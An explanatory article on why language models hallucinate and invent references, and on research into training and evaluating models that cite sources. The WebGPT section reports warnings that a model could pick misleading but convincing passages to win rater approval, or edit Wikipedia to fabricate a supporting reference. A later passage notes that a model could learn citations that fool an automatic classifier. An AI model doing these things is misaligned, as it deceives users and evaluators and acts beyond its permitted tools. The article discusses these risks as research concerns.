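The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about the company's tests, instead describes it as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The model did not answer 46% of the questions correctly, and 88% of that is about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, which matches its score of 13 apart from rounding.

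The current leaders differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. Combined with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. With no penalty for mistakes, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by about nine points. With L = 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2.

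Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because with so few mistakes, a higher accuracy would have put it among the top three for net score. Claude Fable 5.1 may be more useful to someone who checks every answer, but someone who can't check has more reason to prefer a model that abstains.

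## Why do models invent references, and can they cite what they were trained on?

A reference is easier to check than most claims because the work it names either exists or doesn't, but models without search still get references wrong very often. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a way of analysing customers' purchases. The model named an article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" and gave four authors, a year, a journal, a volume and page numbers. No such article exists, but some of the listed authors are real researchers, the journal is real, and "RFM and CLV" comes from a real title.

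References follow a regular format, with authors first and page numbers after the volume. Every bibliography in the training text shows this pattern, so a model learns it as easily as it learns spelling. A particular paper's authors, year and journal are arbitrary facts, like a person's birthday. The paper's subject narrows the choice, but no rule connects a title with the person who wrote it.

When a model hasn't learned which researcher on a subject wrote a paper, it can only guess. The name it picks is plausible but probably wrong, and the model then predicts the co-authors, title and journal with that name as part of the context. It is also unlikely to stop halfway because, as Kalai and Vempala note, training text rarely contains sentences that end with the writer admitting to having no idea.

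Errors also accumulate across a reference's details. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each of five details right, only about 33% of its references would be entirely correct.

### Repeated facts that models still get wrong

The singleton rate predicts errors about facts that appear once in the training text, but most published works appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites is usually listed on its authors' CVs and web pages and in several indexes. Only very recent works should appear just once, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a good predictor to invent titles. They suggest limited capacity as another cause. A network may have far more weights than there are articles, but it also needs them for everything else it learns.

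A fact that appears three times is no longer a singleton, but a network may have to train on it hundreds of times before it can reproduce the fact. Niimi's main experiment supports this, using a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its details appear in the training text. GPT-4.1 suggested five recent papers on each of 20 subjects in computer science, and Niimi looked up all 100. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 matched real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, those with more citations tended to have more accurate references (the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75).

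Niimi estimates that recall starts to become reliable at about 90 citations and is nearly perfect from 1,248. These thresholds are too precise for a sample of 100. The second is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a group that the model reproduced almost perfectly, and some of Niimi's own examples contradict it. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong journal and year for a paper with 12,218 citations, and it gave an article with 19,612 citations a title that seems to blend it with similar works.

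The model tended to get a paper's title and first author right at lower citation counts than other details. It rarely got co-authors and journals right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. This is probably because a blog post may mention a paper's title and first author, while the other details mostly appear in reference lists.

Citation count had almost no relation to whether the model got the year right. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when a subject was popular, but it may have copied the year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the example year. All four incorrect references in Niimi's table of typical errors are dated 2023.

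### An audit of ten models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models working without search. The models named papers on 101 subjects in four academic fields, and a program looked for each paper in three scholarly databases. It scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. The main results count every reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated, which gives hallucination rates from 11.4% to 56.8%.

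Many of those papers exist, though. Another model used web search to check 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, and found that 71 were real. References in this range make up 58% of those counted as hallucinated in the main results. The table shows how much the results depend on the threshold.

| Model | References | Scored below 80 | Scored below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
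| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Only 6% of the references that were counted as hallucinated, or 2.5% of all references, had no detectable resemblance to any indexed work. The models mostly garbled real references, as GPT-4.1 did in Niimi's experiment. A reader can often find the paper behind a garbled reference, but still has to correct the reference.

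Naser concludes that hallucinated citations are "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", because the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any. But the paper's appendix shows that these prompts told the models not to cite papers, authors or references. The program that searched these answers for citations also used stricter criteria than the one that searched answers to the other prompts. The result shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite. Testing whether they cite spontaneously would require prompts that don't mention references.

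Even a better control would show only when models cite, not why their citations are false. If nobody asks a model about birthdays, it won't state false ones, but it still hasn't learned when Ines Halvorsen was born. The wording of a request can also make false citations more likely. Naser's prompts told the models to list at least eight papers and to cite only those they were confident existed, so a model confident about only five had to break one of these instructions.

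Requests for recent papers had a hallucination rate of 74.1%, compared with 55.0% for requests for the most important papers on a subject. The rate for all references was well below both, at 41.7%. That figure probably includes responses to a third type of prompt, which gave the models a list of papers and asked them to choose five. Including these responses would lower the overall rate, because a model that copies from a list of real papers has little opportunity to invent one.

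A rough calculation supports this. Suppose half of each model's prompts asked it to name eight papers from memory and half asked it to choose five from a list. If all the listed papers were real and about 65% of the references from memory were hallucinated, the overall hallucination rate would be 40%. Naser doesn't report separate rates for the two kinds of prompt, so this remains an inference.

If it is correct, the ranking of the models is also hard to interpret. The two GPT-5 models gave about half as many references as most of the others. They may have cited less from memory because they were more cautious, as Naser suggests. But if they chose as many papers from the lists as the other models did, those papers would make up a larger share of their references and lower their rates.

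Differences between fields fit the idea that models need to see a reference many times to cite it correctly. The rate was lowest for language processing and AI, at 26.6%, and highest for structural engineering, at 50.1%, where much of the literature is behind paywalls. Naser also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

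Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The audit left out the largest models and those specialised in reasoning, so it gives no rate for the leading models of 2026.

### Can models detect their own inventions?

A model that invents a title may still have information suggesting that the work doesn't exist. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) by having six models each suggest 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact phrase found nothing. Four experts each checked 100 of GPT-4's titles and agreed with the search on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented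 between 59.6% and 76.7%.

The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the work existed and counted how often the model answered yes. In the indirect method, they asked three times, in separate conversations, who had written the work, and measured how closely the answers agreed. The indirect method is based on police interviews, where witnesses to a real event should agree on details that nobody has suggested to them.

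A model asked twice about "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" might answer both times that the paper exists but give different authors. As with semantic confidence, the signal is how much the answers vary. They should vary less for a work the model has memorised than for one it has invented.

For GPT-4, both methods worked about equally well, scoring a randomly chosen real title above a randomly chosen invented one about 88% of the time. The indirect method did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two methods worked best for every model. Neither method worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models.

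The indirect method fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors all three times. Those two people wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject a real paper if the model can reproduce its title but not its authors.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that invented references are partly a problem of how models generate text, since the same model can often distinguish real titles from invented ones. That seems right for GPT-4, but this ability helps only if something makes the model use it before answering. Looking up each title takes less computation than asking the model several more questions about it, and is more accurate.

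Naser found a similar pattern with repeated requests. If a model gave the same reference in at least two of three attempts, it was confirmed in the databases 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared only once. When at least three models named the same work, the figure was 95.6%, compared with 16.5% for works that only one model named. These figures may be inflated if they include papers from the supplied lists, because models choosing from the same real papers will often agree.

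### Invented references in print

Some invented references get past authors and reviewers. Niimi cites an investigation that found them in nearly 300 papers accepted at three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, with the problem growing rapidly. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, cite another study that found them in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Earlier, a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers whose brief relied on court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Naser warns that later authors may copy a false reference from a published paper. If enough do, a model trained on their papers could learn the false reference as reliably as a real one.

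Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. All three models could search the web. They got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones, which Rao and Callison-Burch interpret as heavy reliance on memory. But GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers also fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those published in 2026, and memory can't explain that drop because the model's knowledge ends in October 2024. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute it to search engines not yet having indexed the newest papers, and the same delay may account for part of the 27.7-point gap.

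After the models revised their references using records that a separate program had fetched from bibliographic databases, 78.3% of the references were entirely correct. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested consulting a database of facts, and argued that this would help even if the database contained only facts from the training text. A network may have learned only part of a reference that a database stores exactly.

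### Learning to predict the source

Ordinary pretraining text seldom connects a claim with the document it comes from, so several research groups have tried adding this connection to the training data.

Meta's Galactica (2022), a model for scientific text, used the citations in existing papers to learn which work to cite in a given context, as Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues explain in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). Special tokens marked the start and end of each citation, so the model could tell citations from ordinary text.

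Galactica was large for its time, with up to 120 billion weights, so this method can work in large models. But it covers only scientific articles, and it predicts which paper a scientist would cite, which may not be where the model learned the claim. A model could learn a result from an encyclopedia and cite the original paper having seen only its title. Such a citation may be correct, but it isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't name a source the model relied on.

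Khalifa and colleagues wanted a model to cite the documents it was trained on. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from parts of those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one document, so it had exactly one correct source.

They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, to predict these documents along with their identifiers. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the identifier of the source, and tested whether it could also cite the other half.

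Putting the identifier once at the end of each document didn't work, even though the model answered most of the questions correctly. Training had taught the model one probability, but the test required another:

learned in training: p(identifier | every sentence in the document)

needed in the test: p(identifier | a question and its answer)

A model can predict a document's identifier accurately from the full text but poorly from a single fact. If a document contains facts about Kyle Goodwin, Lora Johnston and two others, the model can learn that the whole sequence of sentences leads to the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". It never has to predict the identifier from Johnston's employer alone, so training doesn't reward it for connecting the two.

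Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. On documents left out of fine-tuning, the model's first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. The researchers also had to include several copies of each document with its sentences in different orders. This may have helped because the model must predict the first identifier from the first sentence alone, and shuffling puts more of the document's facts in that position. Copying facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

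Repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier once at the end, and training the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier, did less damage but made every answer longer. Khalifa and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. The model was tiny, and real facts are not single sentences that appear in only one place.

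### From invented biographies to real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CitePretrain*, tested the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of newly written fictional documents. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, using document titles as identifiers. Adding the title at the end of each passage, which they call Passive Indexing, again helped little. Repeating it after each fact hardly helped either, because questions about real documents often paraphrase or combine facts instead of repeating a sentence.

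Their alternative, Active Indexing, adds two kinds of machine-written exercises. One names a document and asks about its contents, so the model learns to recall facts from a given source. The other requires an answer that combines facts from several documents and cites their titles, so the model also learns to recall the sources of given facts. The table shows the larger model's citation precision, the share of its citations that support their statement or match the expected source.

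| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Passive Indexing | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 20.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Active Indexing | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

The largest gain over Passive Indexing is 30.2 percentage points, for scientific papers. The paper's conclusion reports a gain of up to 32 points, which matches the difference from fine-tuning alone. Even after these gains, about 70% or more of the citations were wrong.

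The models cited only documents that existed because a program prevented them from writing any title outside the collection, not because they had learned to avoid inventing titles. Khalifa and colleagues restricted identifiers in the same way. This restriction rules out invented references, but a model can still cite the wrong document.

Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, without Active Indexing or a restricted list of titles. Its precision was 23.0% on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and scientific papers. The zero for web pages is unsurprising, because another model had written or standardised many of their titles for the experiment. Wikipedia is easier because an article's title is often the name of the person or thing in the question.

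A separate test on the fictional documents shows why repetition isn't enough. With Passive Indexing, extra passes over the same text strengthened the connection between a title and a whole document, but not between a title and a fact. The model could name the right title for 27.0% of complete documents before the extra passes and 74.6% after them. When it had only a question and its own answer, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.0% after the extra passes. With Active Indexing, it named the right title for 95.2% of complete documents and 54.2% of questions and answers.

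The model's precision was still about 40% when many other titles were closer in meaning to the question and answer than the correct one was, so it was not just guessing titles from the subject of the question.

The original collection contained 390 million tokens, and Active Indexing added about seven times as much text. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so exercises at the same ratio would add more than 40 trillion. Developers could limit the exercises to sources worth citing, such as Wikipedia, as Khalifa and colleagues suggest. Precision was still rising when Huang and colleagues had added 16 times as much text as the original, so better results may need an even higher ratio.

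A larger collection may also make citing harder. Precision was 46.7% in a run with only the fictional documents and 24.4% on the same kind of document in the full collection. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two runs may also have differed in the amount of added text.

Real documents also make it harder to know whether a citation is faithful. In Khalifa's biographies, the model could have learned each fact from only one document, the one with the correct identifier. But a fact in Wikipedia may appear on thousands of other pages, including pages the model was trained on before Huang and colleagues began their own training. A citation can therefore support a claim without being the source the model relied on.

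Quote-Tuning trains a model to quote from a trusted part of its training text. A search program can then find the passage, so the model doesn't need to remember a title or other identifier. Developers sample several answers to a question, measure how much of each one appears word for word in the trusted text, and use preference training to favour the answers that quote more. Because this leaves pretraining unchanged, it should be easier to apply to a large model than Active Indexing. But the search can't verify a paraphrase, and a matching passage shows only that somebody wrote those words, which may be wrong.

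## How do models learn to cite retrieved pages, and can the citations be trusted?

A model with a web page in its input can copy the page's title and author instead of remembering them, which avoids most of the difficulty of citing from memory. But the search still has to find the right page, and the model has to understand the page and cite it for the right claim.

### From recall to reading

Suppose someone asks an assistant with web search when Ines Halvorsen was born. The search query can be the question itself or one that the model writes. A search program ranks documents by how well they match the query, and the system places the highest-ranked documents, or parts of them, in the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer one token at a time, as it always does.

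Some systems rank passages by converting the query and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, trained so that related texts get similar lists. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, give the usual formula:

p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embedding of passage · embedding of query)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If this gives 5 for one passage and 3 for another, the first is e² (about 7.4) times as probable. Other systems, including WebGPT, use an ordinary search engine.

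If a local newspaper's profile of Halvorsen in the input gives the date as 14 March, "14 March" becomes a likely continuation, even if no other page contains the date. The model only needs to have learned how to find a date in a text. Retrieval also lets a model answer questions about events after its training, such as which country won the most medals at the latest Winter Olympics.

The model still keeps everything it learned in pretraining, however, so it can ignore the page and answer from memory.

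### Learning to browse

A base model can't operate an unfamiliar browser, because it has never seen the commands. Nakano and colleagues built a text-only browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 to use it. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of what it had done. It wrote one command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When it quoted a passage, the system saved the text with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model received the question and the saved passages and wrote an answer citing the passages.

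The model first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations, in which people used the same browser to answer questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of them. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest.

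People preferred this version's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers, with the references removed, 69% of the time. Selecting among 64 answers helped more than reinforcement learning. Compared with answers from a model trained only to imitate demonstrations, people preferred the selected answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement learning model's answers 58% of the time. One likely reason is that 64 attempts cover more websites, and the reward model can judge what they found after the browsing is finished.

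References also make the raters' job easier, because checking whether a passage supports a claim takes less knowledge than checking whether the claim is true, and raters agree about it more often. Wen and colleagues found that raters approved convincing answers they couldn't check, and references partly address this weakness of preference training. However, Nakano and colleagues warn that judging answers by their references also rewards a model for choosing passages that raters will find convincing, even if those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They add that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model ever tried it by chance. WebGPT couldn't do this because its browser could only search and follow links.

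### Learning to quote and to decline

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. The system sends the user's question to Google, and the model, which doesn't browse, writes an answer, a document title and a supporting quote as a single string. While the model writes the quote, a program allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the document, so the model can't invent the quote.

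The researchers prompted the base model for tens of thousands of candidate answers and had contractors pick out the good ones, instead of paying people to write examples. About 5,000 of these became the first fine-tuning set. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to support it. They also compared answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. The table shows the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

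| Method | Short factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanation) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Selection again made a large difference. Each column is based on fewer than 125 questions, with margins of error of six to eight percentage points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. The reference answers and evidence that people prepared for the short questions scored 83.5%.

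GopherCite also replied "I don't know" when the reward model scored its best answer below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its short answers and more than 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. The reward was a better guide to when to abstain than the probability the model gave to its own answer.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. Without abstention, the system gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones to 100 short questions. If it abstains on 30 and exactly 90% of its other 70 answers are good, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. It therefore loses 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. Under the scoring rule that takes L points off for each mistake, abstaining this often raises the score only if L is above about 1.3.

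### Supported but false

A page can support a claim that isn't true. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

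Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers. If no page states that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, a truthful model has nothing to quote. Negative claims are generally hard to support with one quotation. To show that no US president was an AI researcher, someone would have to list every president's occupation.

Citing may even have made the model less truthful on this test. The original Gopher, without search, answered 31.0% of the questions truthfully, while GopherCite answered 22.4% truthfully. Part of the difference is that Gopher more often gave uninformative answers, which can count as truthful.

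WebGPT did much better, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. It outperformed every version of GPT-3 the researchers tried. Its answer to a question about smashing a mirror was that you might cut yourself and people might be angry with you. Nakano and colleagues attribute the improvement to Bing's filtering and their instructions to prefer trustworthy sources. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, which may explain why it did worse, though the two tests also used different models and raters.

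However, WebGPT did not reliably prefer good sources. It told a user that the power of thought can make a wish come true. There are usually web pages that support a popular misconception, so a model that no longer repeats it from memory can still quote one of them.

### Counting good citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced two measures that many later studies use. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

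Suppose an answer contains ten statements and eight citations, one of which covers two neighbouring statements. Six citations, including the one that covers two statements, fully support the text they are attached to, so seven statements are fully supported. The other two citations are irrelevant.

citation recall = 7/10 = 70%

citation precision = 6/8 = 75%

Researchers often combine the two into a single score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 72%.

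Either measure alone is easy to satisfy. An answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. An answer with ten statements and a single good citation would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Liu and colleagues also count partial support when citations complement each other. If a sentence claims cycling is good for the heart and for cholesterol, and two cited pages each cover one benefit, both citations count as precise. Neither measure depends on whether the cited page is right, so the Red Bull answer would pass.

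Liu and colleagues used these measures to audit four products, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, in February and March 2023. They sent each one 1,450 questions, including past Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 people rated the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Liu and colleagues required a citation for every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones, which is stricter than most readers would expect and lowers recall.

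Answers that people found more useful tended to have less precise citations (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest that some products copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant. The correlation probably compares the averages of the four products, so it would have only four data points. If this pattern holds more widely, readers can't judge an answer's citations by how helpful the answer seems.

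These results are for early products and are weak evidence of the rates in 2026. Human audits of this size are expensive, so researchers often have another language model judge the citations, but such a judge can reject correct ones. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CiteGuard*, asked GPT-4o to judge citations in computer science papers. It never accepted a wrong citation, but it accepted only 16% to 17% of the correct ones when it could read the cited paper's abstract and 36% to 38% when it had the full text. Small differences in terminology could mislead it. An audit that relied on such a judge would greatly overstate the number of bad citations.

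### Failures of search, reading and attribution

A bad citation can have different causes, and a better search engine fixes only some of them. In a search failure, the page with the answer isn't in the model's input. In a reading failure, the input includes the page, but the model misses or misinterprets the answer. In an attribution failure, the model attaches a claim to the wrong page or to no page.

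*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the search worked but ChatGPT failed at both reading and attribution. Two of the retrieved passages contained the correct figure, 451,225, but ChatGPT left it out of its answer. Two of the answer's three sentences had no supporting citation, and the third cited an irrelevant passage.

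One answer in the 2023 audit stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it cited reported that Webb had confirmed its first exoplanet. Because the page was on the right subject, a quick look at its title would have reassured most readers.

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model fails to find a source and how often it finds the source but doesn't choose it. They took passages from computer science papers, removed a citation from each, and had a model search a scholarly database for the missing paper. The model could take up to five actions, such as running a search or inspecting a paper, and had to select a paper it had found, so it couldn't invent a reference.

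AttriCite is a version of Qwen3-4B trained on 350 of these passages. The model made eight attempts at each passage, and each attempt earned 1 point if it selected the paper that the original author had cited and 0 otherwise. The table shows results on 299 new passages, averaged over three runs.

| Outcome | Qwen3-4B | AttriCite | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and selected the cited paper | 49.4% | 59.8% | 63.7% |
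| Found it but did not select it | 9.3% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| Never found it | 41.4% | 31.9% | 29.1% |

Search failures were far more common than selection failures, and nearly all of the gain came from reducing search failures. The reward didn't specify how to search, so the model had to learn this from whether its final choice was right. The model also improved on biomedical papers, from 42.9% to 54.1%, although all its training passages came from computer science. But the researchers didn't compare it with a model fine-tuned on successful searches, so reinforcement learning may not have been necessary. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model, reached 72.0% without this training.

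The test leaves out some of the hardest cases, because the researchers kept only papers that at least one simple query could find. It also counts only the paper the original author cited as correct. In the CiteGuard study, models suggested papers for each passage, and annotators judged whether suggestions that differed from the author's choice supported the passage at least as well. People found the author's citation only 69.2% of the time. The first suggestion from one model, Kimi K2, matched the author's citation 59.7% of the time but matched a paper the annotators accepted 71.6% of the time, so a right-or-wrong reward based on the author's choice would penalise some good citations.

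Neither study tests whether a model can write a report with accurate citations. *ATTRICITE* cites a 2026 evaluation of research agents, which are systems that search repeatedly and write long reports. The evaluation checks separately whether a link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. *ATTRICITE* also cites evidence that more searching doesn't guarantee more reliable citations.

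### Rewarding each citation

When a model gets one reward for a whole answer, it learns little about which citation was bad. Huang, Hu and colleagues instead gave separate rewards for including the key facts, supporting each sentence, and making each citation relevant. They added or subtracted 0.2 points for each key fact, sentence and citation. To check whether the cited passages supported a sentence, they used a classifier trained to detect whether one text implies another.

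Suppose an answer has three sentences with one citation each, and the last sentence is unsupported and its citation irrelevant. The answer also includes only two of three key facts. The reward has three parts, for key facts, supported sentences and relevant citations, and each part comes to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, for a total of 0.6. A conventional reward would assign the whole 0.6 to the end of the answer. The fine-grained version assigns −0.2 to the end of the third sentence and −0.2 to its citation, so training can discourage that sentence and citation without discouraging the first two sentences.

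The researchers started with LLaMA 2 7B, which cited sources for very few sentences even when the prompt contained examples. They first fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's cited answers. They then used the rewards to select good continuations, sentence by sentence, for further fine-tuning, and to train the model with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the selected continuations generally helped more than reinforcement learning, and using both worked best. The resulting model beat ChatGPT by an average of 4.0%, 0.9% and 10.6% on three sets of questions. Fine-grained rewards did better than a single reward on almost every measure.

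The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the training rewards came from the benchmark's own scoring functions. A model trained this way could learn to produce citations that the classifier accepts but that don't support the claim. Huang and colleagues also tested the model on questions that required expert knowledge, and it could still produce answers with supporting citations, but much of that evaluation was automatic too.

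Some attribution failures may go back to pretraining. In ordinary text, "[1]" refers to whatever comes first in that document's bibliography, so the symbol has no fixed connection with any source. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that models therefore learn to treat citation markers as generic placeholders. Their method replaces the model's internal representation of each marker with the average representation of the words in the cited document, so a marker for an article on Canberra would carry some information about Canberra. They also train the model to predict where a citation belongs and to match it to the right document. They report average gains over the best earlier method of 5.8% in citation quality and 17.4% in answer correctness. These results fit their explanation, although the method changes several things at once.

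### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can cite sources as it writes, or a system can add citations to a finished draft. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods of each kind, nearly all based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, coverage is the share of expected citations that appear in the answer, and correctness combines citation precision and recall.

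| Test | While writing: coverage | While writing: correctness | Afterwards: coverage | Afterwards: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage on every test, and citing while writing was clearly more correct only on FEVER. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing while writing when precision matters most.

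The FEVER results are hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall almost identically, but if recall were 27%, correctness could be at most 43% even with perfect precision. Coverage and recall must therefore be measuring different things.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of when citations are added. The most advanced method for adding them afterwards searches for evidence repeatedly and checks the citations, while its counterpart for citing during writing relies on step-by-step reasoning. Having retrieved documents seems to have mattered more than timing. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% when the model cited while writing.

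Two library experts also checked 100 answers for each method and test. The sources supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of the others. Some citations were fabricated or came from outside the collection in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. The averages include methods without retrieval, which may explain why these last two figures seem very high for systems that look things up.

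If a system writes a draft from memory and then searches for pages that agree with it, those pages can't be where the claims came from, a problem that these measures don't detect.

### Did the model use the page?

A citation is faithful only if the model relied on the source when it produced the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a 2024 paper by Wallat and colleagues, distinguishes faithfulness from correctness, which requires only that the source support the claim. For example, a model might recall from pretraining that two drugs interact and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. The document supports the claim, so the citation counts towards recall and precision, but the model would have made the same claim without it.

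Such a citation doesn't harm a reader who checks the page. But most readers don't check every link, and they take a citation as a sign that the claim came from the source. If the model is answering from memory, it may get a fact wrong and still cite the closest matching page.

GopherCite's format leaves room for this. The probability of its output is

P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)

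The model writes the answer first and then chooses a quote to go with it. The documents are in the input from the start, so they can influence the answer, but Menick and colleagues state that their method does not try to guarantee that the quoted passage influenced it.

One way to test a citation is to remove the cited sentence from the input and see how much less probable the answer becomes. *SelfCite* (2025) turns this test into a training signal, which needs no human labels. The change can be measured as

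ln p(answer | full input) − ln p(answer | input without the cited sentence)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Halvorsen's birthday a probability of 0.95 when it has the newspaper profile. Without the sentence that contains the date, the probability falls to about 1/365, which is chance. The natural logs of the two probabilities differ by 5.85, so the answer clearly depended on that sentence. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 with an encyclopedia article and 0.97 without it, the logs differ by only 0.02, because the model could already answer without the article.

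The test can mislead when several pages contain the same fact. Removing one sentence then changes little, even if the model would have relied on it without the others. A partial remedy is to remove everything except the cited sentence and see whether the answer remains likely. That can't settle the Canberra case either, because the answer there stays likely whatever is in the input.

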